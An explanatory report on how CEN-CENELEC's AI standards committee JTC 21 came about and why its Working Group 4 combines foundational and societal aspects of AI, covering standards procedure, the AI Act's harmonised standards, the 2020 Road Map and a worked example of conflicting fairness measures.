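# Origins of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 4 on foundational and societal aspects of AI

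## How European AI standards are made

Working Group 4, "Foundational and societal aspects", is a group of experts that drafts European standards on artificial intelligence (AI). It is one of five working groups in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), through which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, deal with AI. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps a JTC 21 task group to publish, reports that in September 2024 the group was working mainly on the trustworthiness of AI, with further projects on fundamental rights and ethics and a first look at environmental sustainability. The group's origins matter because it drafts several of the standards meant to give practical content to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The Act sets out in general terms what a high-risk system (one that could seriously affect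 people's health, safety or rights) must achieve. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and recital 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason.

### Members, delegations and experts

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, covers general subjects, and CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, covers electrical ones. They and the telecommunications body ETSI are the three organisations that the EU and the European Free Trade Association officially recognise as makers of European standards, according to CEN-CENELEC. CEN's members are national standardisation bodies, such as DIN in Germany and Danish Standards in Denmark, and CENELEC's are national organisations that it calls National Committees (CENELEC, 2025). An engineer or a lawyer who wants to work on AI standards normally applies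 through the body in their own country.

CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out the common rules for this work. It replaced a 2025 edition, so some details may have differed when JTC 21 began in 2021.

Under CEN and CENELEC rules, each national member sends a delegation to a technical committee, and the delegation must present a national view that takes account of all the interests affected. CEN and CENELEC use a joint technical committee when a subject concerns them both. Their Technical Boards, on which each member has one permanent delegate, must both agree to create it after a 12-week consultation, and at least five countries must commit to take part. In a joint committee, the CEN and CENELEC members from the same country send one common delegation.

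Working groups draft the standards. National members appoint the experts, who serve "in a personal capacity" and do not speak for their countries. The rules still advise them to know the national position, because a draft that ignores it may fail when the members vote. Organisations with observer status in the parent committee can also appoint experts, which allows consumer bodies and trade unions to take part in the drafting. The parent committee chooses a convenor to run the group. The group writes the text but does not vote on the finished standard. It also helps to deal with comments and refers problems to the committee, especially those that affect the committee's other work.

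The committee also decides what the group is for. In guidance dated February 2022, CEN asks the parent body to specify exactly what the work covers and excludes. The public description of Working Group 4 is much less detailed. DIN's page on the group, *Foundational and societal aspects*, gives its scope in one sentence: "This WG deals with foundational and societal aspects of AI".

The rules may be part of the explanation. To create a subcommittee, a committee must send the Technical Board a full justification, with a precise title, scope and programme of work. The rules set no such condition for a working group, and they restrict working documents to the bodies that take part in the work. A committee can therefore divide its subject among working groups without publishing its reasons. Closed drafting has since drawn official criticism. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the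 matter on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

### From work item to publication

A standard starts as a work item, a document that a committee has agreed to develop. National members, technical committees, the European Commission and European trade or scientific organisations can propose one. The Technical Board decides whether to take the project on, and at least five members must commit to participate. From then on, a "standstill" bars members from publishing any national standard that would prejudice the European one.

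The Board can also delay projects. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that on 30 September 2025 the Board postponed every new AI proposal without a direct link to the Commission's request for AI Act standards. The pause lasts until the mandated standards have gone through public enquiry and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. A new project on professional ethics, for example, would have to wait if it fell outside that request.

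Once the work item exists, the working group writes successive drafts, which the committee sees. The committee's chair decides, on the basis of consensus, when a draft is ready to go out. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. A draft can therefore go forward even if a country objects and fails to persuade the others. If the committee cannot reach consensus, it can decide by majority, but it must record the opposition.

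The draft then goes to public enquiry under the prefix "prEN". For 12 weeks the national members collect comments, and they also vote on the draft. Interested people in a member country can comment even if they do not belong to its standards organisation, as ETUC pointed out in December 2025. The committee must decide how to handle each comment. It can delegate this to the working group, but it must approve the results itself.

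If the members vote in favour and the committee accepts no technical changes, the committee may go straight to publication. Otherwise it prepares a final text, with the prefix "FprEN", for an eight-week formal vote. Members can approve, reject or abstain, but they cannot approve with conditions and must give reasons if they reject.

Large countries count for more in this vote. In CEN, a standard passes if at least 55% of the members voting approve it and their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71% of the weighted votes. For work that the Commission has requested, both organisations also count the votes of one class of members separately.

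CEN treats a draft as ratified one month after circulating a positive vote result, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*. If the result is negative, the committee can put a modified text to a second vote, turn the draft into another type of document, pass the work to the international level or drop it.

Once a European standard is published, each national member must adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard, normally within six months. This happens in 34 countries, according to *Alignment between European and International standards* (2025), a report from the High-Level Forum (HLF) that advises the Commission on standardisation. In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules that would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation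 pressures* (2026).

The process described so far is for European standards (ENs). Committees can also produce two lighter documents, the technical specification (TS) and the technical report (TR).

| Document | Content | Approval | Effect on national standards | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN | Requirements | Public enquiry and, unless the committee skips it, a formal vote | Members adopt the EN and withdraw conflicting standards | At least every five years |
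| TS | Requirements on a subject that is still developing or lacks enough support for an EN | One 12-week weighted vote | Conflicting national standards may stay | At least every three years |
| TR | Information only | One vote, normally of 12 weeks, by simple majority | None | No fixed interval |

The EN is by far the most common. CEN-CENELEC reports that the two bodies' joint catalogue held 22,809 ENs at the end of 2025, compared with 813 technical specifications and 889 technical reports. The choice of document type has legal consequences because only an EN can become a harmonised standard. For example, JTC 21 is preparing a technical report on how its AI Act standards fit together. According to DIN's project entry, the report will contain no requirements and cannot be used to establish conformity with the Act.

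### Harmonised standards and presumption of conformity

Under EU law, a harmonised standard is an EN that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the Commission's request. It brings a legal benefit only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission makes its request through a legal act called a standardisation request, which lists the documents it wants and sets a deadline. The standards bodies can refuse a request, but they accepted the one on AI in 2023.

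The standards are drafted through the ordinary process, but under closer supervision. Commission officials attend the meetings of JTC 21 and its groups as observers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do not take part in the drafting but check whether the drafts fit the aims of the Act. A 2025 presentation in the files of the Council of the EU suggests a fairly strong presence, with the Commission's AI Office participating "actively" in the working groups and continually assessing the drafts. Outside consultants, under a contract with the firm EY, also assess harmonised standards. In work shared with the international bodies, they do so at the committee-draft, enquiry and final-vote stages, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026).

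After publication, the Commission reviews the standard again. If it finds that the text accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the first such citation for the AI Act on 19 October 2026, for EN 18286:2026 on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

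Under the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them. For example, a company that has to show that people can properly oversee its system can do so by showing that it followed the standard's relevant clauses, instead of arguing its case from the general wording of the Act. An authority that disagrees then has to prove that the system does not conform.

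The presumption of conformity covers only the standard's subject, so following a standard on quality management does not create a presumption that a company meets its human oversight duties. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. Authorities can still rebut the presumption, and companies can demonstrate compliance without using the standard. As a fallback, the European Commission can adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption under its *Article 41*.

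Even so, these experts have considerable influence for people acting in a personal capacity, because public authorities must accept conformity with the standards they write as evidence of compliance. This is more worrying when a standard covers trustworthiness or fundamental rights than when it covers the dimensions of a plug, because experts may disagree about values as well as engineering.

### International standards and SC 42

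About half of all European standards, 11,432 at the end of 2025, are identical to standards from ISO or IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. Two agreements produce this overlap, and KAN's *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations* describes how each works.

The Vienna Agreement of 1991 sets out how CEN and ISO cooperate. Committees that share a subject can exchange information or send observers to each other's meetings. They can also develop a standard together, with one committee leading (ISO's by default) and both organisations holding their enquiries and votes in parallel. If both approve, the same text becomes an ISO standard and an EN. CEN can also adopt a finished ISO standard.

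CENELEC works with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced agreements from 1991 and 1996 and ties the two more closely than CEN is tied to ISO. CENELEC first checks whether IEC can develop a proposed standard, and parallel voting is the default, with no special arrangement needed between committees. Accordingly, around 80% of CENELEC's standards are identical to or based on IEC's, while about 35% of CEN's catalogue has a link to ISO. Among the harmonised standards that CEN has put forward for citation, the share with such a link is 28.5%.

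That lower figure is consistent with CEN-CENELEC's statement that CEN gives priority to ISO only where international standards meet European legal and market needs. If the consultants find that a shared draft does not satisfy EU law, the final vote can stop for up to 12 weeks. The committees may then revise the text, remove its link to the law or separate the European project from the international one.

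ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how organisations can set up a management system for AI. The European Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard. EN 18286 covers this quality management system.

The High-Level Forum's report compares using international standards with writing European ones. International standards let a company build one product for many markets, and they draw on a larger pool of experts. When Europe writes its own standards, the work can give more attention to EU policy, and social and consumer groups get better support to take part. The forum rated as highly important the risk that international work might reflect European values less well. Its case study was machinery, but the argument seems at least as strong for the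 societal side of AI.

The international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which is part of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. Its scope is standardisation in artificial intelligence, and it also advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI applications. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute, in the United States, as its secretariat. The parent committee proposed SC 42 in 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

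Part of JTC 21's task is to identify and adopt international standards, including those of SC 42. The other part, according to CEN-CENELEC, is to meet European market and societal needs and to support EU legislation, principles and values. In May 2024 its engineering group, Working Group 3, was doing both kinds of work. ETUC reported that the group's projects on logging and natural language processing ran jointly with ISO and IEC under ISO's lead. It also listed items on bias and the quality of datasets, but mentioned no such partnership for them.

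## From the Focus Group to a permanent committee, 2018 to 2021

Before they created JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC ran a temporary Focus Group on AI. Its members, more than 80 experts, studied which AI standards Europe needed but wrote none themselves. Their main product, a report called the Road Map of September 2020, recommended a permanent committee.

The sources give different dates for the group's start. The European Commission's *(A.) Policy and legislation*, the AI chapter of its plan for standardisation in information technology, gives December 2018. Bezombes (2021), who co-chaired the group and was well placed to know, gave 2019 in *AI and Cybersecurity*. The Dutch trade publication Computable mentioned a group founded in May, presumably May 2019. One may be the date of the decision to set up the group and another the date of its first meeting, but this is a guess.

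### The task and the ethics guidelines

According to Computable, the group was working on the Commission's behalf to find out which standards Europe in particular needed so that AI applications would work safely, reliably and within ethical limits. Its members believed such standards could help developers weigh their choices while building a system. The group also explored whether CEN and CENELEC should have a committee for AI.

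By then the EU already had a body working on the ethics of AI. The Commission had appointed a High-Level Expert Group to advise it on AI strategy, and that group produced four documents. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) describes all four and names the group's work as the basis for "EU ethics" in European standards. The best known of them, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, lists seven requirements:

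- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The Expert Group later turned the guidelines into a checklist for developers and users of AI to assess their own systems. Its other two documents were about policy and investment. One contained 33 recommendations, and the other covered how to apply them in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

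The seven requirements are awkward for a standards committee because they are not all engineering subjects. Engineers know how to test robustness, but societal well-being is outside their field. Fairness is somewhere in between, since a developer can calculate error rates for different groups of people but has to decide which differences matter. A committee that used the guidelines could treat ethics as a separate subject with its own experts, or have every group address it in its own drafts. The Focus Group had to take a position on this, and JTC 21 later faced the same question.

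In February 2020 the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning support for research and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust" based on EU values and fundamental rights. The Focus Group wrote the CEN and CENELEC response to the White Paper. According to the European Commission, that response and the Road Map were the only documents the group published.

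### What the Road Map recommended

The Focus Group compared the work under way in the standards bodies with what Europe would need. The main gap it found was that existing work did not explicitly cover European values and rights. This was an argument for a European committee, even though SC 42 had been developing international AI standards since 2018.

To avoid duplicating work, the Focus Group advised the new committee to consider SC 42's work first, and it did not make foundational standards a first priority. These are the standards on which the others depend, such as agreed terms and a common description of how AI systems work, and SC 42 was already writing them. By 2021, according to the European Commission's list of SC 42's projects, its Working Group 1, "Foundational AI standards", was preparing a standard on concepts and terminology, another on systems that use machine learning, and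 the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001. A separate European vocabulary would have taken several years and left companies with two sets of definitions.

Bezombes described the same plan in 2021. The new committee would endorse most SC 42 standards as the basis of the European ones. He also listed safety, ethics and sovereignty as possible subjects for European initiatives, and security with a question mark. JTC 21 followed this approach for terminology, and soon picked out the SC 42 standards on concepts and on machine learning for adoption in Europe.

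In Table 3 of the Road Map, the Focus Group suggested five possible working groups for the new committee. Four would cover trustworthiness, governance, ethical and societal concerns, and safety, and the fifth would advise the chair. The table below compares those four subjects, along with foundational standards, with how SC 42 had organized its work by 2021.

| Subject | Road Map's suggestion for Europe, 2020 | SC 42's arrangement, 2021 |
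|---|---|---|
| Foundational standards | No group | Working Group 1 |
| Trustworthiness | Its own group | Working Group 3 |
| Ethical and societal concerns | Its own group | One project in Working Group 3 |
| Governance | Its own group | A joint group with another subcommittee |
| Safety | Its own group | No group of its own |

Neither SC 42 nor the Focus Group put foundational and societal matters together. In SC 42, the group on trustworthiness handled the project on ethical and societal concerns, ISO/IEC 24368, along with risk management and software quality, while a different group handled terminology. The Focus Group had a separate group for ethical and societal concerns and left foundations to SC 42. The Road Map therefore contains a clear precedent for the societal half of Working Group 4, but not for the foundational half or for the decision to combine them.

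Table 3 was only a suggestion, and the Focus Group could not bind its successor. The table's categories overlap. A standard on fairness could go to the group on trustworthiness or the one on ethical and societal concerns, and a standard on accountability for a system's mistakes could go to either of those or to the group on governance. An advisory group for the chair might have been meant to settle such cases, although this is an inference from its place in the list.

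### Can a standard deal with ethics?

A separate group on ethical concerns makes sense only if standards bodies have something to contribute on ethics. Many people would doubt that they do, and it would be strange for the standards process to decide what is right. Its experts are unelected and work by consensus among the interests that take part, and companies pay for copies of the resulting standards.

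The Focus Group largely accepted this objection in chapter 5 of the Road Map. It held that nobody should standardise ethics itself, but that a standard can describe the ethical characteristics of a particular system and the risks that come with them. Whether those characteristics are acceptable is then a matter for the law.

The argument depends on separating description from judgement. For a system that ranks job applicants, for example, it is a matter of fact how often it wrongly rejects qualified people, whether an applicant can get an explanation, and what personal data it uses. Two people who disagree about whether employers should use such systems can still agree on these facts, provided that they have a common method for finding them. Standards are meant to supply that method. The legislator can then forbid systems below a certain level, or allow them for some purposes and not for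 others.

As an illustration, the Focus Group proposed a datasheet for AI systems modelled on energy ratings. A refrigerator's label shows its efficiency class, from A to G, and how much electricity it uses in a year. Buyers decide for themselves how much electricity use is acceptable, while separate EU rules keep the least efficient appliances off the market. The datasheet would describe an AI system's ethical characteristics in the same way, without setting the level required. A hospital could use it to compare two products, and a regulator could demand more of a system that sorts patients than of one that recommends music.

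This would improve on the High-Level Expert Group's checklist, which helps an organisation assess itself but gives outsiders no easy way to compare its answers with those of other organisations.

Measurement is the weak point, and the Focus Group's Road Map lists measuring fairness among the difficulties. Fairness is harder to measure than electricity use, a single physical quantity for which any competent laboratory will get about the same figure. There are several definitions of fairness, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

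Suppose a bank uses a system to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would default, and group B has 100, of whom 20 would.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
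| Share of reliable applicants wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The system finds 80% of the future defaulters in each group, and flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both, so it is fair by those two measures. But a reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The bank cannot make all three figures equal across the groups as long as the groups default at different rates and the system makes some mistakes.

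The experts who draft the standard therefore have to choose which measure goes on the datasheet, and that choice is partly ethical. The Focus Group wanted to avoid having them make such choices. They make another when they decide which characteristics to include, and another if they combine several scores into one rating, because they then have to decide how to weigh privacy against transparency.

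I do not think this defeats the proposal, but it does narrow it.

A datasheet can report several measures of fairness and leave the choice between them to the law. This preserves the division of labour only if the law determines which measure applies.

### The founding of JTC 21

A new joint committee had to meet the three requirements already described: the consultation, the approval of both Technical Boards and the five committed countries. CEN-CENELEC's *New CEN-CLC/JTC on ‘Brain-computer Interfaces’* (2025) shows what the Boards decide in such cases. They used it to open a consultation in December 2025 on a committee for devices that connect brains to computers. The draft decision lists the committed countries, sets a preliminary scope, assigns the secretariat to a national member and asks the committee to submit its final title and scope after its first meeting. The Boards count replies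 differently, with CENELEC treating silence as a yes and CEN treating a vote to postpone as a no.

That paper traces the three requirements to earlier decisions by the two Boards. CEN's decision is numbered BT 006/2020, so the requirements were probably in force when the Boards voted on JTC 21. Neither the decision on JTC 21 nor the list of countries that first committed to the work seems to be public.

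CEN and CENELEC announced the new committee on 3 March 2021 in *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence*. They said Europe needed standards to ensure trustworthy AI systems that respect the fundamental values and human rights recognised in Europe. The Focus Group had found the same gap.

The announcement names two documents as the basis for the committee, the response to the White Paper and the German Standardization Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence. It does not mention the Focus Group's own Road Map. Seven weeks later, CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards support the EU ambitions on Artificial Intelligence* named the White Paper response and the Road Map, but not the German document.

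About 300 experts contributed to the German roadmap, according to DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*, covering seven topics and making five central recommendations. But they presented it only on 30 November 2020. If the Boards held a full 12-week consultation before the announcement, it must have begun by about 9 December. The German results could have influenced the proposal at the last moment, or through experts who had seen drafts. The March announcement may also have mixed up two documents with similar names. The Road Map is more likely to have been the committee's blueprint, because the 2022 business plan takes the committee's objectives from the committee's scope and the Road Map.

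Danish Standards took on the secretariat, and Kim Skov Hilding signed the business plan as secretary. The OECD profile *Sebastian Hallensleben* names him as chair of JTC 21 but does not give the date of his appointment. Hallensleben worked on digital trust and AI at the German technology association VDE.

Bezombes still referred to a future committee on "AI and data", but the final title is "Artificial Intelligence", and data moved into the scope. JTC 21 produces standards on AI and the related use of data, and advises other committees whose subjects involve AI. Its scope also includes adopting international standards and serving European needs and EU law.

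That scope names neither ethics nor foundational standards, whereas the draft scope for the committee on brain-computer interfaces lists both "foundational definitions" and "ethical design principles". JTC 21's founders left themselves free to organise these subjects as they liked, and the scope does not explain why they later combined them.

On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal gave the new committee a much more definite job, because it relied on harmonised standards to supply the technical detail behind its legal requirements. The European Commission later listed the areas where it was most likely to need new standards:

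- data governance and data quality
- record keeping
- transparency and information for users
- robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity
- human oversight
- risk management and testing
- conformity assessment
- quality management

There is no entry for ethics. The proposal was meant to protect fundamental rights through requirements on the design and management of systems, so much of the societal work would have to go into standards on subjects such as oversight and transparency.

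This also made the argument of chapter 5 harder to sustain. The Focus Group had assumed that standards would be descriptive and that judgements would be left to the law. Under the proposal, the law set broad requirements, and compliance with harmonised standards gave a presumption of conformity. Where the law does not specify how much human oversight is enough, the experts who write the standard have to decide at least part of that question.

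JTC 21 started work on 1 June 2021. The Focus Group had disbanded, and its documents and assets passed to the new committee. CEN-CENELEC calculated in the business plan that the standards for the Act had to be ready by the end of 2024. That gave the committee three and a half years, and CEN-CENELEC estimated that a European standard takes about three to five years to develop.

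## How the committee divided its work, 2021 to 2023

JTC 21 had to decide which experts would draft which standards. Its business plan of 16 March 2022 contains a strategic framework for this, which CEN-CENELEC presented as the basis for future working groups and proposals for new standards.

### The 2022 framework

The plan's Figure 3 shows the framework under four headings:

- Ethical and societal aspects: "human-centric, sustainable, secure, inclusive and trustworthy" AI
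- Foundational standards: levels of automation and autonomy, and descriptions of the domains in which AI systems operate
- Engineering: technical requirements on about two dozen subjects, including safety, accuracy, data, risk management, transparency, fairness and sustainability
- Conformity assessment: maintenance, monitoring, auditability and traceability, along with the operation of systems already in use

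The foundational block is narrower than its name suggests, as it does not mention terminology, the most obvious foundational subject. It includes levels of automation, which are scales like the one car makers use, from driver assistance to full self-driving. It also includes operating domains, the conditions for which a developer designs a system, such as motorways in dry weather. Both are useful to almost anyone who writes an AI standard.

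The ethical heading contains only a description of good AI, with no subjects for standards. It reads more like an aim for the whole committee than a job for one group. Most of the specific social subjects are under engineering, including bias, prevention of discrimination, accessibility and "green AI".

Figure 3 gave little indication that there would be a group on "foundational and societal aspects". CEN-CENELEC noted that the framework "does not specify titles or scopes of future WGs".

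### The groups that JTC 21 formed

The committee formed one advisory group and three drafting groups. Working Group 1 is the Strategic Advisory Group. Working Group 2 covers operational aspects, Working Group 3 covers engineering, and Working Group 4 covers foundational and societal aspects. Working Group 5, on cybersecurity, followed in November 2023. It grew out of a task group in Working Group 1, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness.

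The table compares these groups with the earlier plans and with SC 42, whose structure had changed a little since 2021.

| Subject | Road Map, 2020 | Framework, 2022 | SC 42, 2023 | JTC 21, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic advice | Group to advise the chair | Not included | No group | WG 1 |
| Foundational standards | No group | Own block | WG 1 | WG 4 |
| Ethical and societal concerns | Own group | Own heading | Project in WG 3 | WG 4 |
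| Trustworthiness | Own group | Engineering | WG 3 | WG 4, with related work in WG 2 and WG 3 |
| Data, design and testing | No group | Engineering | WG 2, WG 5 and a joint group on testing | WG 3 |
| Operation and conformity assessment | No group | Conformity assessment | No group of its own | WG 2 |
| Governance | Own group | Engineering | No group of its own | No group of its own |
| Safety | Own group | Engineering | No group of its own | No group of its own |
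| Cybersecurity | No group | Engineering | No group of its own | WG 5, from November 2023 |
| Uses and sectors | No group | Not included | WG 4 and a joint group on health | Task group in WG 1 |

The committee followed the Road Map's suggestion of an advisory group more closely than its other four suggestions. A Danish Standards slide in *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) labels Working Group 1 the "Chair Advisory Group".

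JTC 21 also divided subjects that SC 42's trustworthiness group handles together. It assigned risk management to Working Group 2 and the treatment of bias to Working Group 3. iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 4* lists the classification of transparency information under Working Group 4. Working Group 4's closest international counterpart is therefore SC 42's trustworthiness group, although the word "foundational" suggests a different SC 42 group.

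### When Working Group 4 began

The resolution that created Working Group 4 does not seem to be public, but other documents narrow down the date. According to the business plan of March 2022, the committee had not yet established any working groups, but CEN-CENELEC expected it to do so "during 2021/22".

The committee's expert subgroups on operational, engineering and societal aspects were at work by the end of 2022. Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at the University of Artois, described them in *Bulletin No 120* (2023) of AfIA, the French association for AI, citing a presentation that Hallensleben, the committee's chair, gave on 19 December 2022. The full title of Working Group 4 appears in Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Luxembourg data sheet dated 12 July 2023.

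The committee therefore probably created the group between March and December 2022. The March date is less certain, because the secretariat may have written that part of the plan some months before dating it. The group may also have begun with societal aspects alone and added foundational aspects by July 2023. Ho-Dac mentions only societal aspects, but she was summarising and may have shortened the title.

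### Why foundations and society share a group

The Road Map and the 2022 framework had both kept the two subjects apart. In February 2021, Bezombes also listed "concept and terminology" and "societal/ethical" as separate dimensions of the future committee's work.

No public document, including the one-sentence scope that DIN publishes, explains why the committee then joined them. Any explanation of the motive is therefore an inference, even where documents support the facts it relies on.

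The simplest explanation for why Working Group 4 covers both foundations and society is that these subjects were left over. The framework had four headings, but the committee formed three drafting groups. Working Group 3 took engineering, and Working Group 2 took the operation of systems and conformity assessment. The committee may have combined the remaining two subjects without any theory of what they had in common.

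The committee may have considered three groups enough because SC 42 was already making progress on foundational work. The Focus Group wanted to build on that work, and SC 42 published its standard on AI concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. The foundational block in the framework also contained only two subjects. A separate group would have needed a convenor, a secretariat and regular meetings, which is a lot of organisation for so little drafting. This account of the committee's reasoning is a fairly strong inference.

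The committee probably grouped foundational topics with societal ones, rather than with engineering, because both are about shared concepts more than about building or running a system. This is an inference, but the group's later work fits it. Working Group 4's transparency document, for example, sets out kinds of information about an AI system and relates them to what different people need. A patient may want to know that a system was used in a diagnosis, while a hospital needs to know which patients the developer tested it on. To draft such a document, experts have to agree on terms and on whose needs count. Defining "trustworthiness" likewise requires them to decide what people are entitled to expect from a system.

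Another possible reason is that both subjects cut across all AI systems, but this does little to single out Working Group 4, because most of JTC 21's work also applies across sectors. The framework partly supports this reason by describing the levels of automation as "horizontal", meaning that they apply in every sector. Risk management and data quality apply in every sector too, but they went to other groups. In slides from 2024, CEN-CENELEC described horizontal standards as the base on which standards for particular sectors should build.

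There is also a reasonable case against pairing foundational and societal aspects in one group. The two subjects need different people. Someone good at defining levels of autonomy may know little about discrimination law, and an ethicist may have no interest in operating domains. Experts can usually settle a definition by finding wording everyone can use, but a dispute about acceptable effects on society may have no such solution. A busy group may also neglect one of the two subjects.

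This seems to have happened to the foundational half. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Working Group 4 as the group that examines "ethical and societal impacts of AI" and leaves out foundations. In October 2025 the committee began its technical report on how the AI Act standards fit together, which will include an overview of key terms and concepts. That is foundational work in the ordinary sense, but DIN lists Working Group 1 as responsible for the report.

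A more serious objection is that if one group has "societal" in its name, engineers in the other groups may assume that social questions are not their job. The 2022 framework avoided this by including fairness and discrimination in the engineering requirements. JTC 21 kept some of that arrangement when it gave the work on bias to Working Group 3, so Working Group 4 was never the only group working on social subjects. The drawback is that the groups' titles do not show clearly how the work is divided.

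The rules allowed the committee to separate foundational and societal aspects. Before a working group sets up a subgroup, CEN requires it to consider proposing a new working group, which is the preferred option. The committee took this route for cybersecurity in 2023. It kept foundational and societal aspects together, either because the combination worked well enough or because nobody felt strongly about it.

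### How work reaches a group

Working Group 4's scope is so short that its work depends largely on which work items the committee gives it. At a webinar on 24 November 2023, Hallensleben said that some items come from the top, through law and policy, and others from below, through experts and national committees. The slides are in Danish Standards' *Future EU legislation on AI and the important role standards play*.

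In the top-down work, the Strategic Advisory Group lists what Europe needs, using the Focus Group's report, the successive drafts of the AI Act and the Commission's standardisation requests. It then looks for existing work by SC 42, ETSI and IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards. Any need that existing work does not meet becomes a possible activity for JTC 21. For example, if the law required providers to keep automatic records of what a system does, and an international standard covered only half of what those records must contain, the advisory group could suggest adapting that standard or writing a European one.

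Companies and experts take their ideas to a national committee or to a temporary group within JTC 21, which can turn them into a formal proposal.

Both routes lead to a ballot of the national standards bodies, and a proposal that passes becomes a work item. Under the business plan, the committee's work programme then lists the number and title of the responsible working group, the item's scope and target dates, and any link to a Commission request or a directive. Neither the plan nor the slides explain how the committee chooses between two groups that could reasonably take the same item.

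A proposal on "AI-enhanced nudging" is an example of bottom-up work. Nudging means steering people's choices through design without forbidding any option, and AI can tailor the design to each person. The French standards body AFNOR had an ad hoc expert group on "Ethics/Nudging", according to Futuribles' *DEVILLERS Laurence*. This group was probably the source of the proposal, although the documents do not prove it. The British standards body BSI put a JTC 21 proposal on the subject out for public comment in *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 N 148 AI-enhanced Nudging*, and the work ended up in Working Group 4. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that pays experts to work on standards, later supported a project on nudging in the working group.

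The proposed document was to offer definitions and concepts as well as guidelines, so in this case one document would cover both the foundational and societal aspects named in the group's title.

Much of the group's early work seems to have come from its members rather than from the Commission. In January 2024 the group was working on sustainability, nudging, the characteristics of trustworthy AI and the skills of professional AI ethicists. The Commission's request, adopted on 22 May 2023, covers ten subjects much like those the Commission had listed earlier, and neither list has an entry for ethics. Of the group's four subjects, only trustworthiness had an obvious connection with the request.

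This is partly because JTC 21 had formed its drafting groups before the Commission adopted the request, so it did not design them around the ten subjects. Some subjects fit clearly into one group, as data quality did in Working Group 3. Human oversight was harder to place, because it depends on how engineers design a system, how an organisation runs it and what society expects of the people in charge.

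### The convenors

The earliest public list of the groups' leaders seems to be a slide in Hilding and Fischer, dated 2 May 2024. Some of the leaders it lists may not have been the first to hold the post.

| Group | Leaders in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| WG 1 | Patrick Bezombes (France) and Francisco Medeiros (Belgium) |
| WG 2 | Emilia Tantar (Luxembourg) and Ansgar Koene (United Kingdom) |
| WG 3 | James Davenport (United Kingdom) and Anders Kofod-Petersen (Denmark) |
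| WG 4 | Laurence Devillers (France) |
| WG 5 | None listed |

Bezombes co-chaired the Focus Group before becoming vice-chair of JTC 21. StandICT.eu's *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group* lists him as the advisory group's convenor. Danish Standards, the committee's secretariat, also ran the secretariats of three working groups.

Devillers is a professor of AI at Sorbonne University who studies social and emotional robots and the ethics of AI, and she co-chaired the AFNOR group on ethics and nudging. Her appointment to Working Group 4 suggests that, at least by 2024, the committee gave more weight to the group's societal work than to terminology and levels of automation.

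Enrico Panai, an AI and data ethicist who also works in France, appears to have succeeded her. StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai* lists him as "convenor" and describes his work on nudging and on the skills of AI ethicists, both Working Group 4 projects. The change must have come after the May 2024 slide, but the date does not seem to be public.

### Societal subjects and wider participation

The word "societal" in Working Group 4's title refers to the subject of its standards, not to society's participation in the committee. The Task Group on Inclusiveness, part of Working Group 1, is responsible for that participation. Philippe Saint-Aubin chaired the task group in 2023.

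The distinction is easy to miss because the Commission also used "societal" to describe people. In its request, it insisted on "effective participation of the relevant stakeholders", including small companies and "societal stakeholders". In April 2023, AfIA published Ho-Dac's judgement that representatives of large technology companies, many of them from outside Europe, made up most of the working groups' membership. This applied to every group, so giving one of them a societal title could hardly correct it.

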